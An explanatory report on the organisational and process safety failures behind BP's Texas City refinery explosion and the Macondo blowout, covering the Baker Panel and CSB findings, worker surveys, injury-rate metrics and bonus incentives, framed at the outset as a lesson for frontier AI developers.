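# Process safety culture failures at BP Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, and the comparison with AI developers

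## The two accidents and the difference between personal and process safety

The oil and gas company BP had two major accidents in the United States. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. On 20 April 2010, a well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people and starting one of the largest oil spills on record. BP's figures for ordinary workplace injuries had looked good before both accidents, and investigators came to see those figures as part of the problem.

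The claim at issue is that a company can get steadily better at preventing the common injuries it counts while its risk of a catastrophe grows unnoticed, because injury counts are a poor measure of the state of its safeguards against explosions. Writers on AI have applied this claim to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies can count everyday AI harms such as abusive output, bad advice or fraud, but they have almost nothing to count for catastrophic risks such as a mass-casualty weapon or a loss of control over AI systems.

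### The accidents

The Texas City refinery, 30 miles southeast of Houston, was BP's largest. BP took it over in 1999 when it merged with the American oil company Amoco, which had owned the site. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit that makes components for petrol overfilled a distillation tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) estimates that about 7,590 gallons escaped into the open air, less than a large road tanker carries. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near office trailers, and injured another 180. The authorities ordered 43,000 people to stay indoors, and financial losses passed $1.5 billion.

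Macondo was a BP well about 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana. On 20 April 2010 the crew of the rig Deepwater Horizon was sealing the well, so that a production facility could extract the oil later, when oil and gas broke through, rose to the rig and ignited. The explosions and fire killed 11 of the 126 people on board and seriously injured 17 others, and the rig sank. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days, according to Claims Journal (2016). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) gives the total release as 4 million barrels, citing a federal court ruling. BP estimated its costs at $61.6 billion in 2016. Bousso's *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion* (2018) reports that the company raised its estimate after a batch of late claims came in at about seven times what it had expected. One settlement commits BP to pay $8.8 billion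 in annual payments over 15 years to restore natural resources, according to the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council, the group of state and federal bodies that spends the money.

About 180 barrels of liquid reached the air at Texas City, roughly 1/22,000 of the volume released from Macondo, but more people died at Texas City. The death toll depends heavily on how many people are near the vapour when it ignites.

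BP ran the Texas City plant itself, while Macondo involved three companies. BP, the operator, held the lease and was responsible for the well's design. Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the Deepwater Horizon and ran it with its own crew. Halliburton, an oilfield services company, pumped the cement that was supposed to seal the bottom of the well. In an arrangement like this, each company can assume that another is managing a given hazard. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean both had rigorous risk policies on paper, but that neither made sure they were put into practice at Macondo.

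### Two kinds of hazard

The fullest account of the distinction between personal and process safety comes from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. Personal safety, or occupational safety, means preventing slips, falls, vehicle accidents and similar events that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions, blowouts and toxic releases from equipment that holds hazardous material or energy.

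A worker who climbs a wet ladder to read a gauge can see the hazard. Fairly simple precautions, such as training, boots with good grip and a handrail, protect against it, and if they fail, one person gets hurt.

Corrosion can thin a pipe from the inside for years. The people who walk past it every day can't see the danger or do much about it, and better boots would not protect them. Their safety depends on whether an engineer chose the right steel, whether an inspector measures the pipe wall on schedule, whether a manager pays for a new pipe in time, and whether anyone has put an office next to it. The contractors who died at Texas City were in a similar position. The nearest trailers stood 121 feet from the drum that released the liquid, and most of the people killed or injured in the explosion did not need to be in the area during the start-up.

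Engineers call each of these protections a barrier, which means any equipment, procedure or check intended to stop a hazard from becoming an accident or to limit the damage. The Baker Panel divided barriers into hard controls, such as alarms and better system design, and soft controls, such as operating procedures, training, supervision and the experience of front-line operators. A well has both kinds. Heavy drilling mud pushes back against the oil and gas, cement seals the bottom, and a blowout preventer, a stack of closing devices on the sea floor, can shut the well if the mud and cement fail. The Chemical Safety Board counts people as barriers too, because someone on the rig generally has to notice in time that the well is flowing and close the preventer.

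Several barriers in a row make accidents rare, but they also make it hard to notice when one has stopped working. Suppose, as a made-up example, that something goes wrong at a plant once a year and that the plant has three independent barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. An accident happens only if all three fail, so the yearly risk is one in a thousand. If one barrier stops working and nobody repairs it, the risk rises to one in a hundred. The plant would still have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with 99 per cent before, so a clean ten-year record is weak evidence that all three barriers work. The Baker Panel similarly warned that time without a process accident can breed complacency: "People can forget to be afraid."

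The panel said that a site can have an effective system for personal safety without having one for process safety, and gave BP's five US refineries as an example. The two kinds of safety are still related. The panel accepted the view in the research literature that most accidents of either kind result from defects in the systems a site uses to prevent them, so there is some reason to hope that a company that is good at preventing falls will also be good at preventing explosions.

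### What companies count

Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as injuries or leaks, while leading indicators measure whether safeguards are working before harm occurs. The share of equipment overdue for inspection is a typical leading indicator, since it reflects both the condition of the plant and managers' control over it. A low share doesn't guarantee safety, because a pump can pass its inspection and fail a week later.

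Loss of containment, an unplanned release of material from the equipment meant to hold it, ranges from a dripping flange to the Macondo blowout. The Baker Panel classed the number of such releases as a lagging indicator. It is one for the leaks it counts, but a run of small leaks can also be a warning of a large one, so whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends partly on which accident one is worried about.

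Personal safety has a well-established lagging indicator in the recordable injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year. (A case is recordable, roughly, if it needs more than first aid or keeps the worker from normal duties.) The formula is:

recordable injury rate = (recordable cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management*, a firm with 7 cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 7 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 3.5. Because the rate adjusts for the size of the workforce, a manager can compare it with last year's figure or a competitor's.

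The formula does not account for the severity of a case. The official rate excludes deaths. BP's own version included them but, as the Chemical Safety Board noted, gave a death the same weight as an injury. BP had about 1,800 employees at Texas City. In a workforce of that size, at 2,000 hours each, either fifteen deaths or fifteen cuts that needed stitches would have raised BP's rate by 0.83.

When the Baker Panel reported in 2007, the United States had no generally accepted lagging indicator for process safety. The panel doubted that a count of past accidents could measure process safety on its own, because process accidents are infrequent and often have unrelated causes. It wanted companies to develop leading indicators. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had recently proposed using leading and lagging indicators together so that each would check the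 other.

Safety culture means the shared values, assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation treats hazards, but definitions differ over which of these comes first, and the difference affects what counts as evidence. If culture is mainly values and attitudes, a workforce survey can measure it. James Reason and Andrew Hopkins, two well-known writers on industrial accidents whom the Chemical Safety Board cites, prefer to define it by collective practices, because a company can act to change those. An investigator studying practices has to examine logbooks and overdue repairs as well as ask people what they believe. Reason also wrote, in a passage that the Baker Panel quotes, that "no organization is just in the business of being safe", and the panel treated the balance a company strikes between safety and production as part of its culture.

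### Who investigated, and what they were asked to do

The inquiries had quite different jobs. These are the main ones for Texas City:

- James Stanley, a former federal workplace safety official, led a team that audited the refinery for BP after the explosion. It reported on 15 June 2005 on operations, maintenance, contractors and the control of work.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, looked for breaches of its rules. In September 2005 BP agreed to a $21 million fine, a record at the time, to settle more than 300 violations.
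- BP's own investigation team, under the executive John Mogford, had the task of finding the root causes and recommending ways to prevent a repeat. It issued its final report on 9 December 2005.
- The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 on BP's corporate oversight of safety and its safety culture at all five of its US refineries.
- The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents and cannot fine or prosecute, reported in March 2007 on the technical and organisational causes of the explosion. It also examined OSHA's record at the refinery.

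For Macondo the list is longer, and these are the ones that matter most:

- BP (September 2010) and Transocean (June 2011) each published an internal investigation of the causes.
- A National Commission, which President Obama set up in May 2010, reported in January 2011 on the causes of the disaster and on how to reform offshore drilling.
- A Joint Investigation Team from the US Coast Guard and the offshore drilling regulator held the formal federal inquiry and reported in stages during 2011.
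- A committee of the National Academy of Engineering examined the technical causes and reported in December 2011.
- A federal court in New Orleans had to decide who was legally at fault and how much oil had escaped. It gave its main rulings in 2014 and 2015.
- The CSB completed its report in April 2016. Leading members of a congressional committee had asked it in June 2010 to take the case, because its work on Texas City put it in a good position to judge BP's safety culture.

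The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is a better authority than the Baker Panel on why the tower at Texas City overflowed and what lay behind it, although people often cite the panel as if it had explained the explosion. The CSB called on BP to commission the panel in August 2005, in what the CSB describes as its first urgent recommendation ever. BP announced the members that October and paid for the work. Under its charter, the panel was not to "affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event" and was to avoid duplicating the CSB's search for root causes. It could not compel documents and took no interviews under oath. It also had no comparable evidence from any other company, so it could not say whether BP was better or worse than its rivals. Its report is a close look at five refineries in 2006, the year after the explosion.

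The date of a report on Macondo matters because some evidence took years to emerge. The prospect of litigation limited what BP and Transocean gave to investigators and the public. Transocean disputed the CSB's right to investigate and began to comply with its subpoenas only in 2013, and some crew members who had invoked their right to silence did not testify until a trial in 2016. Of the major reports before the CSB's, all except Transocean's either came out before the tests on the blowout preventer were complete or lacked the full data from them. Where an early report and the CSB disagree about that device, the CSB had more evidence.

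## What the Baker Panel and surveys of workers found

The Baker Panel examined all five of BP's US refineries: Texas City, Carson in California, Cherry Point in Washington state, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. Panel members toured each plant and held a public meeting nearby. Their staff interviewed about 360 hourly workers and contractors, with no lawyer or BP representative in the room, and about 350 refinery managers, supervisors and professionals. BP's lawyers sat in on the interviews with senior refinery managers. The panel and its staff reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents, but BP withheld legally privileged papers and a few others it considered sensitive.

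For the technical reviews, a team of five or six outside engineers spent two weeks at each of four refineries, checking whether safety procedures existed and whether staff followed them. At Texas City the panel agreed, at BP's request, to rely mainly on an audit that BP already had to arrange under its settlement with OSHA. The engineers worked by sampling and moved on to another area once they had found a weakness, so their reviews are good evidence that a problem existed at a refinery but poor evidence of how common it was.

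### The culture survey

The panel could not find a suitable questionnaire on process safety, so it wrote one with 65 statements. For each statement, workers could answer that they agreed, tended to agree, tended to disagree, disagreed or had no opinion. In May 2006, 7,451 of the 10,298 employees and contractors at the five refineries filled it in, or 72 per cent. The response rate ranged from 65 per cent at Whiting to 76 per cent at Texas City.

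The panel judged the answers by a stricter standard than most employers would apply to a staff survey. It thought that a problem deserved managers' attention once around 20 per cent of a group gave the worrying answer. A company might be content if 75 per cent of its workers liked their boss, but it is more serious if 25 per cent of refinery workers think their colleagues take shortcuts around process safety, because one shortcut can be enough to cause an accident.

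The table covers employees who work close to the hazards, such as operators, maintenance workers and engineers. It shows the percentage who gave the reassuring answer to three of the statements.

| Reassuring answer | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culture here encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 95 | 86 | 87 | 72 | 67 |
| Workers do bother to report minor process incidents and near misses | 77 | 54 | 62 | 47 | 56 |
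| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety improvement | 83 | 80 | 69 | 56 | 54 |

Cherry Point did best on all three, and Texas City and Toledo did badly on all three. The second row is arguably the most serious, because minor incidents are the least harmful warnings a refinery gets. Even at Carson, which the panel thought had a generally good culture, barely half of these employees believed that their colleagues reported minor incidents.

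The answers also varied with rank. At Texas City, 46 per cent of contractors and 33 per cent of operators said that process safety came second to production in their work group, but only 7 per cent of operations managers did. At Toledo, 54 per cent of operators and 12 per cent of operations managers disagreed that management gave process safety a high priority "through actions and not just empty slogans".

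Many hourly workers at Toledo told the panel that budget limits left equipment unrepaired. Managers knew that workers believed this but said they were mistaken, because the maintenance budget had been growing since 2002. The panel treated the survey as evidence of what people perceived, and it can't settle which side was right. But a gap this wide is a problem in either case, because the managers either did not know the condition of their own plant or had failed to convince the people who ran it that repairs would get done.

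Managers sometimes gave less favourable answers than other employees. At Texas City, 61 per cent of maintenance managers said that workers sometimes worked around process safety concerns rather than report them, a higher share than in any other group there. At BP's other refineries, 7 to 21 per cent of maintenance managers said the same.

### Trust between workers, managers and contractors

At Cherry Point, people at every level described the workforce as a family. The plant is fairly small and remote, most of its staff live in the same community, and many of them had helped to build it. Its safety committee of 60 volunteers, including hourly workers, contractors and managers, met for a full day each month and had a budget of $750,000. Cherry Point was the only one of the five refineries without a union, but the Baker Panel did not think this explained its strong culture. The Carson refinery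 is evidence for that view, since its union and managers got on well and almost everyone interviewed there felt able to report a hazard.

At Texas City, the union had been on bad terms with both management and the contractors for years. Many operators still traced the refinery's safety problems to 1985, when Amoco abolished the job of chief operator, an hourly worker who monitored a unit and supervised its operators. Some workers told the panel that they had kept quiet about hazards because they feared retribution from supervisors. Others said supervisors had taken training tests for workers.

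The Toledo refinery had four plant managers in six years, and workers complained that each new team arrived with a different priority. In the survey, about half of its operators and 24 per cent of its operations managers said they could not challenge a management decision on process safety without fear of the consequences.

The panel listed Whiting with Texas City and Toledo as a refinery where BP had not established an open and trusting environment, yet most people interviewed there thought that relations between the union and management were good. The worst hostility was between BP's unionised maintenance workers and non-union contractors. The BP workers refused any job that mixed the two groups, and the panel found that the tension kept them from sharing information.

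Culture varied too much among the five refineries to describe easily as a single BP culture, and the panel did not try to. Cherry Point and Carson came to BP with the oil company ARCO, and their better habits seem to predate the purchase. Texas City's troubles also predate BP, and most workers at Whiting, another former Amoco plant, thought BP had made it safer. Toledo's problems are harder to attribute to a previous owner, because BP had owned it far longer than the other four and it had one of the weakest cultures of the five. The panel faulted BP for giving refinery managers wide discretion without making clear what it expected of them on process safety.

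### Inspections, audits and too many initiatives

The Baker Panel's findings on inspections and audits have received less attention than its remarks on culture, but they may be the stronger evidence because they are about what people did rather than what they thought.

BP worked hard to find defects and often fixed them promptly. But some stayed open, and auditors found the same problems again on later visits. Overdue equipment inspections and tests were the clearest example. A repeat finding suggests that someone dealt with the listed item, such as one late test, without fixing what made it late.

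Even at Cherry Point, a BP audit team raised concerns about overdue inspections in 2002. Four years later, the Baker Panel's engineers found that the refinery had gone longer between tests of its relief valves, which let pressure out before a vessel bursts, than its own procedure allowed. Some managers quickly rejected the finding. The panel suspected that the refinery's success had led to overconfidence there. In addition, 72 per cent of Cherry Point's hourly workers said that their own sense of loyalty to their unit put them under pressure to work considerable overtime, the highest figure at any of the five refineries.

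The engineers found only one hazard that they considered imminent, at Whiting. Some relief valves have a rupture disk beneath them, a thin plate that breaks at a set pressure. If pressure builds up between the disk and the valve, it pushes back on the disk, which then breaks only at a higher vessel pressure than the designers intended. On one tower, the engineers found higher pressure than intended behind seven of eight disks. Every quarterly log from the previous two years showed the same problem. Operators had been recording evidence that a safety barrier had failed, but nobody had acted on it. BP corrected the fault quickly after the engineers reported it.

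The culture survey revealed little of this. Only 10 per cent of the Whiting employees close to the hazards said that workers did not regularly follow written operating procedures, compared with an average of 14 per cent across the five refineries. Many of them may have been right about the procedures they knew, but workers cannot report weaknesses they do not recognise.

BP's audits were poorly designed to catch such a problem. They relied heavily on the company's own staff and focused on whether each refinery complied with the law and had the required management systems. The panel saw little sign that BP used the audits to check whether those systems worked, or how a refinery compared with the industry's best practice. An auditor could confirm that operators had filled in the pressure log every quarter without asking why the readings were too high.

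The panel also criticised BP for launching too many initiatives. Well-meaning corporate managers had ordered more programmes than refinery staff could keep up with, and the panel thought this overload might have weakened process safety. Staff at Cherry Point had a similar fear and resented instructions from head office, including those meant to reduce process risks. They had some reason for this resentment, but it also made it easier to dismiss an outsider who was right about the relief valves.

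### Whether BP was exceptional

Although the panel could not compare BP with its rivals, it wrote that it was "under no illusion" that such deficiencies were limited to BP.

The most direct evidence on other refineries comes from *Beyond Texas City* (2007), a survey by the United Steelworkers, the union that represented hourly workers at 71 of the 149 US refineries. In January 2006 the union sent a questionnaire to its local branch at each of the 71, and 51 replied. Those 51 refineries belonged to 22 companies, including BP, and made up 49 per cent of the country's refining capacity. McQuiston, Lippin and colleagues (2009) presented the results in an academic journal, in a paper also titled *Beyond Texas City*.

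The questions concerned particular hazards that had contributed to the deaths at Texas City. The share of refineries reporting each one was:

- 78 per cent for trailers or other unprotected buildings in hazardous areas during the previous three years
- 70 per cent for people in vulnerable areas during a start-up or shutdown who did not need to be there
- 66 per cent for vents that release material from process units straight into the air

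Ninety per cent of the refineries had at least one of the three, and 43 per cent had all of them. One branch described an accident very similar to the one at Texas City. During the start-up of a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, the blowdown tower overflowed and a vapour cloud formed but did not ignite.

Many of these hazards also remained after the explosion. Of the refineries with such vents, 58 per cent had taken no action, which is not very surprising because replacing a vent takes money and engineering work. Keeping people away from a unit during startup is much cheaper, yet 46 per cent of the refineries where this was a problem had done nothing about it.

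The survey warrants caution because the United Steelworkers union negotiates with these companies over safety and staffing, and its local leaders chose who filled in the form. Some of the summary figures also sound worse than the answers behind them. The union reports that 87 per cent of branches rated the management of process safety at their refinery "less than very effective", but that includes the 66 per cent of branches that chose "somewhat effective". Only 21 per cent called it ineffective. The figures on trailers and vents are more reliable, because anyone at a refinery can count both.

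Two other sources support this conclusion but add less. The Center for Public Integrity (2011), an investigative news organisation, reported process safety lapses across the industry and counted 44 refinery workers who had died on the job in a decade, although injury rates were lower than in many other heavy industries. Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the BP baker report*, invited 5,106 subscribers to a process safety mailing list to answer questions about the panel's report. Only 384 replied, and people who cared about the report were probably the most likely to do so. Of the 331 respondents who had read at least some of the report, 63 per cent thought that about three quarters or more of its findings applied to other plants.

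BP was not alone in tolerating the physical hazards that made the explosion so deadly, but this evidence does not show whether it was typical or among the worst in an industry with widespread faults. The union did not report BP's refineries separately, and two plants with the same kind of vent can differ greatly in how well they maintain alarms or train operators.

### Surveys made before the accidents

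The panel's survey came more than a year after the explosion. Managers at Texas City had commissioned an earlier one from a consultancy, the Telos Group, which surveyed 1,080 people at the site and interviewed 112. Telos reported in January 2005, about two months before the explosion, and found exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident.

The plant manager's summary of the results, as the Baker Panel relates it, began with the good news that the site had focused more on safety over the previous two years. It then covered unclear responsibilities, worries about the condition of the equipment, complicated procedures and inadequate training. The five points that the panel lists do not include the fear of a catastrophe. But managers knew about the danger, since the refinery's own safety plan for 2005 named as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

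The survey before Macondo was much more reassuring. In early 2010, after four fatal accidents, Transocean had the consultancy Lloyd's Register review the safety culture of its North American division, including the Deepwater Horizon. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Lloyd's Register called the rig's culture robust and largely fair. Almost everyone on board felt able to raise a safety concern and expected action if the rig's own managers could deal with it. But the crew thought they had little influence over decisions higher up in the company, and Lloyd's Register noted inconsistencies in how people applied the risk management policies. The summary for the whole division is dated 2 July 2010, ten weeks after the blowout, so Transocean's managers may not have had the full results in time.

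The crew judged the rig's safety by its rate of lost-time incidents (injuries serious enough to keep someone off work) and described that rate as a key driver of safe behaviour. The rate measures personal safety and indicates little about whether a crew will notice that a well is flowing. The crew also considered Transocean's method for planning risky tasks sound, even though the company was not putting its own risk policies into practice at Macondo. Their answers were probably honest, since they felt safe from falls and dropped tools and trusted their supervisors.

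BP also received a favourable assessment after the blowout. In an October 2011 expert report for the federal court case, Kathleen Sutcliffe concluded that the company had created "a well elaborated safety culture", citing its policies and its efforts to learn from incidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted that these were real strengths but objected that she had not assessed whether anyone followed the risk policies at Macondo. The board preferred to judge a culture by comparing what a company says it does with what its people do.

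Of the two surveys made before the accidents, one was alarming and the other mostly reassuring, and a disaster followed each. Two cases can't show whether such surveys predict accidents. A proper test would measure attitudes at many sites and then count leaks and fires. The panel surveyed only five refineries, once, so its data can't provide that test. Major accidents are also too rare to make the test easy. If each refinery had a 1 per cent chance of a major accident in any year, 50 refineries would have about five in ten years, too few to separate the effect of culture from that of age, size or luck. Researchers would have to count smaller leaks instead and assume that whatever predicts those also predicts explosions.

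Accidents can also affect how workers answer these surveys. Psychologists use the term safety climate for employees' perceptions of how much priority their organisation gives to safety, which is roughly what the surveys measure. A 2010 study by Beus and others, cited by Rodríguez and colleagues, found that injuries still affected safety climate more than a year later. The panel surveyed Texas City less than 14 months after the explosion, so the refinery's low scores may partly be a result of it. The Telos survey took place before the explosion, but two fatal accidents at the refinery earlier in 2004 could have affected its results.

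The Telos findings were a clear warning, and the refinery had plans for improving its culture, but the Baker Panel judged those plans largely ineffective. The two months left before the explosion were too short to rebuild trust or replace old equipment. Managers had time to move the trailers or keep people out of the area during the start-up, but they would not have known to do either from a finding that workers were frightened. The union's questionnaire would have been more useful because it covered where the trailers were and who was near a unit when it started up.

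## What the companies measured and rewarded

In July 2004, the head of BP's refining and marketing business visited Texas City, and the refinery's managers reported their best recordable injury rate ever. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average.

A month later, the refinery's process safety manager gave other plant managers very different figures. Process safety accidents at Texas City had cost BP $136 million so far that year, more than 90 per cent of such losses in its refining business. Over five years, the refinery's share had been 45 per cent.

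### Two sets of figures at Texas City

Texas City's process safety group, a manager and four coordinators, kept its own indicators. One was the share of process safety actions (repairs and other fixes arising from audits, hazard reviews and accident investigations) that the refinery had closed. The refinery's target was 90 per cent.

| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2004 | Part of the 2003–04 bonus? |
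|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | Higher | Best ever (July) | Yes |
| Losses of containment in the year | 399 | 607 | No |
| Process safety actions closed | 95% | 79% | No |

Losses of containment rose by 52 per cent, from about eight a week to nearly twelve. Better reporting is unlikely to explain the rise at Texas City, because the refinery's own safety plan for 2005 warned that staff were not reporting every incident for fear of the consequences, and the equipment was out of service more often in 2004 than in 2002. The annual count must have used a much broader definition than a 2002 study for BP, which found only about 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 combined.

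The closure rate was worse for actions that came from investigating the refinery's own process safety incidents, both accidents and near misses. By the end of 2004, the refinery had closed only 33 per cent of these actions.

The Baker Panel accepted that BP had made significant progress on personal safety, so the injury figures probably reflected a real improvement. But workers told the consultants who surveyed the site in late 2004 that they felt blamed when they got hurt. This gave them a motive not to report minor injuries, though it is not evidence that anyone falsified the rate.

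Deaths also barely affected the rate, because BP counted each one as a single case. A contractor fell to his death at the refinery in May 2004, two months before the managers reported their record. In September, hot water and steam killed two more workers.

### How the bonus worked

BP had a bonus scheme at Texas City called the Variable Pay Plan, and refining executives in London approved the payouts. Half of the bonus depended on "cost leadership" and a tenth on safety. The CSB found that the recordable injury rate was the only safety measure in the plan for 2003 and 2004.

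A simplified example shows what this meant for someone deciding how much attention to give to leaks. Suppose the target bonus is $10,000, and that a score of 1 means the refinery has exactly met a goal:

bonus = $10,000 × (0.5 × cost score + 0.1 × safety score + 0.4 × score on everything else)

If the refinery meets all its goals, the bonus is $10,000. The safety score stays at 1 and the bonus at $10,000 even if leaks rise from 399 to 607, as long as the injury rate stays on target. Beating the cost goal by 20 per cent as well, perhaps by putting off inspections, raises the bonus to $11,000. The safety score would have to fall to zero to cancel out that gain.

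The real plan may have had caps and thresholds that change the numbers. A leak that shut down a unit might also have lowered the refinery's score on another goal. But a leak that injured nobody and didn't interrupt operations would have cost the staff no money.

Managers also had individual performance contracts, which strongly influenced their annual bonuses. Financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight, while health, safety and the environment together usually counted for less than 20 per cent. The safety measures were deaths, injuries that kept someone off work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents. They did not include leaks, so a rising number of leaks would not lower a manager's bonus.

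Some evidence suggests that these incentives changed behaviour. The refinery's process safety manager said that the closure rate had fallen since 2003, when the company removed it from the bonus formula. The figures fit this account, but it concerns one change at one refinery, which had other troubles in those years that could have left people with less time to close actions. The Baker Panel, however, reported that BP had never included process safety targets in its refining bonuses. The closure rate may have been part of a local formula at Texas City. On either account, BP paid no one there a bonus for process safety in the two years before the explosion.

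The three deaths in 2004 did not reduce the site's bonuses. The plant manager told supervisors that their safety efforts had prompted the group vice-president for refining to "raise our VPP [Variable Pay Plan] scores and improve all of our payouts". In early 2005, the refinery added closing process safety actions to its own site goals, but the CSB found that the measures in the bonus plan and the managers' contracts stayed the same.

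Adding a leak count to the contracts would not have solved the whole problem, because each contract covered only one year. The cost of an inspection appears in this year's accounts, while the benefit is a slightly lower chance of an explosion over many years. Texas City had also had nine plant managers since 1997. Even if skipping maintenance raised the yearly risk of a disaster to one in a hundred, a manager who stayed for a year would very probably leave before one happened. The consultants who surveyed the site wrote that managers found it more acceptable to save money on the condition of equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

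After the explosion, BP cut some executives' pay. John Browne, the group chief executive, received a bonus for 2005 that was 40 per cent smaller than the previous year's, although the company had just had its best financial year ever. BP did not give the Baker Panel a reason, but the panel inferred that Texas City was at least part of it. Bonuses for senior executives in refining and marketing averaged 13 per cent less than those of their peers in BP's other two businesses. The panel did not think this was enough to show that BP had held them accountable. By the time the panel reported, BP had dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors over the accident and had put the plant manager on paid leave.

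### Macondo

BP and Transocean judged the safety of the Deepwater Horizon in much the same way. On 20 April 2010, company officials flew out to the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time incidents, and the well blew out that evening. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's summary of its preliminary findings, *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012), compares this with Texas City, where contractors had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their injury record when the explosion happened.

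These coincidences are striking but don't prove much, because companies often hold such events and a disaster rarely follows. The measures these companies used are better evidence.

In its final report on Macondo, the CSB found that BP's corporate policies focused on production, personal safety and lagging indicators. The individual performance plans of BP's staff, including employees who worked on the Deepwater Horizon's operations, also lacked process safety measures. The Baker Panel had criticised the same omission three years earlier, although its recommendations covered BP's refineries, not its wells.

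The two companies also had a joint document that was supposed to reconcile their safety rules. It covered six personal safety subjects, such as the height at which a worker needs fall protection, but not loss of well control. Transocean's 2004 assessment of major hazards on the rig led to 27 recommendations, almost all about personal safety. None dealt with a blowout or with gas getting into the riser, the pipe that connects the well to the rig.

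Transocean's bonuses are harder to explain than BP's. According to the CSB, the company's two main measures of safety were total recordable injuries and its Total Potential Severity Rate. After the blowout, Transocean gave itself zero for injuries, but it still scored well enough on potential severity for its top managers to receive safety bonuses.

At Texas City, the bonus plan had no measure that responded to process hazards. Transocean's second measure was based on severity, and a blowout is about as severe as a rig accident can be. Yet executives still earned a safety bonus in the year of the blowout, so the measure must have given it very little weight. The CSB found that Transocean had recognised before the accident that it needed process safety indicators.

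How crews responded to kicks would have been a more useful measure. A kick is an unplanned flow of oil or gas into a well, and it can lead to a blowout if the crew does not notice it and respond in time. A little over a month before the accident, the Deepwater Horizon crew was slow to respond to one. BP investigated and discussed the matter informally with Transocean, but the CSB found no sign that Transocean changed anything as a result.

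In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, the Sedco 711 in the North Sea, had also been slow to react when oil and gas entered a well. Drilling mud, oil and gas came up onto the rig floor but did not ignite, and the blowout preventer sealed the well. Transocean wrote up the lessons but did not communicate them effectively outside the North Sea.

If either company had tracked how long its crews took to detect a kick, both events would have counted as bad results, but they would have affected an injury rate only if someone had been hurt. Two slow responses do not establish a trend, and Transocean operated many rigs, but they were warnings that crews could be slow to detect a kick, and on 20 April the crew's lives depended on detecting one in time.

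### Regulators used injury rates too

The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, had reinforced the companies' focus on personal safety. It had given BP and Transocean a total of 15 safety awards, and BP was a finalist for another at the time of the blowout. The CSB found that the agency chose candidates mainly on their personal safety figures.

OSHA used injury rates to decide which workplaces on land to inspect. This was a reasonable way to find employers with many ordinary injuries, and it improved in the 1990s when the agency began collecting figures for individual sites. However, it directed inspectors away from refineries like Texas City, where injury rates were low but a single accident could kill many people.

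OSHA had known about this problem for 15 years. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. In its report on the accident, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer injuries than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, and promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when setting its priorities. In 1992 it introduced a process safety regulation and a new type of inspection to enforce it, which could last weeks or months. OSHA was to choose sites by factors such as their accident history and the toxicity of their chemicals, not by their injury rates.

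OSHA's better method of choosing sites had little effect because the agency hardly ever used it. Its ten regional offices were each supposed to nominate five sites a year, which would have produced about 500 nominations between 1995 and March 2005. The CSB counted nine planned inspections by federal OSHA under the programme in that period, none of them at an oil refinery. States that run their own safety agencies did another 48, including six at refineries. At that combined pace, inspecting each of the roughly 2,800 plants in the targeted industries once would have taken about 500 years.

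In the years before the explosion, OSHA carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, as part of a local programme. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints and referrals. It planned no inspection for 2004, although three workers died at the site that year. During two decades in which at least ten people died there, OSHA collected $77,860 in penalties.

Poor targeting was only part of the reason. An OSHA official told the CSB that the agency had only one fully trained and experienced team for these inspections nationwide, with three or four inspectors. The team was in Houston, close to Texas City, but it was too small to have covered many plants, however well OSHA chose them. Britain had 105 inspectors for its high-hazard sites, and they spent between 80 and 150 days a year on each of the country's nine refineries.

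The federal government also had better information about the danger than an injury rate. BP had told the Environmental Protection Agency that, in the worst case, the refinery could release enough hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, to cause serious harm up to 25 miles away, in an area where 550,000 people lived.

### Missing, unrewarded and misread data

Counting the wrong things was only part of BP's problem with data. Its failures were of three kinds, which call for different remedies.

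The gauge on the tower that overflowed at Texas City could not measure liquid above a certain level. The liquid had risen above that level in more than three quarters of the start-ups during the previous five years, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. The control system stored the readings, but operators did not report them and managers did not review them. The refinery planned to track how often its units went outside their safe limits but had not yet started.

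Flammable material had also escaped eight times before from the vent system that released the liquid in March 2005. The CSB found that BP had left three of those releases out of its databases and recorded the other five as environmental releases. BP had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In 2004, meanwhile, the refinery logged 48,000 observations of how its people worked as part of a programme to correct unsafe behaviour, but the programme did not usually look at process safety.

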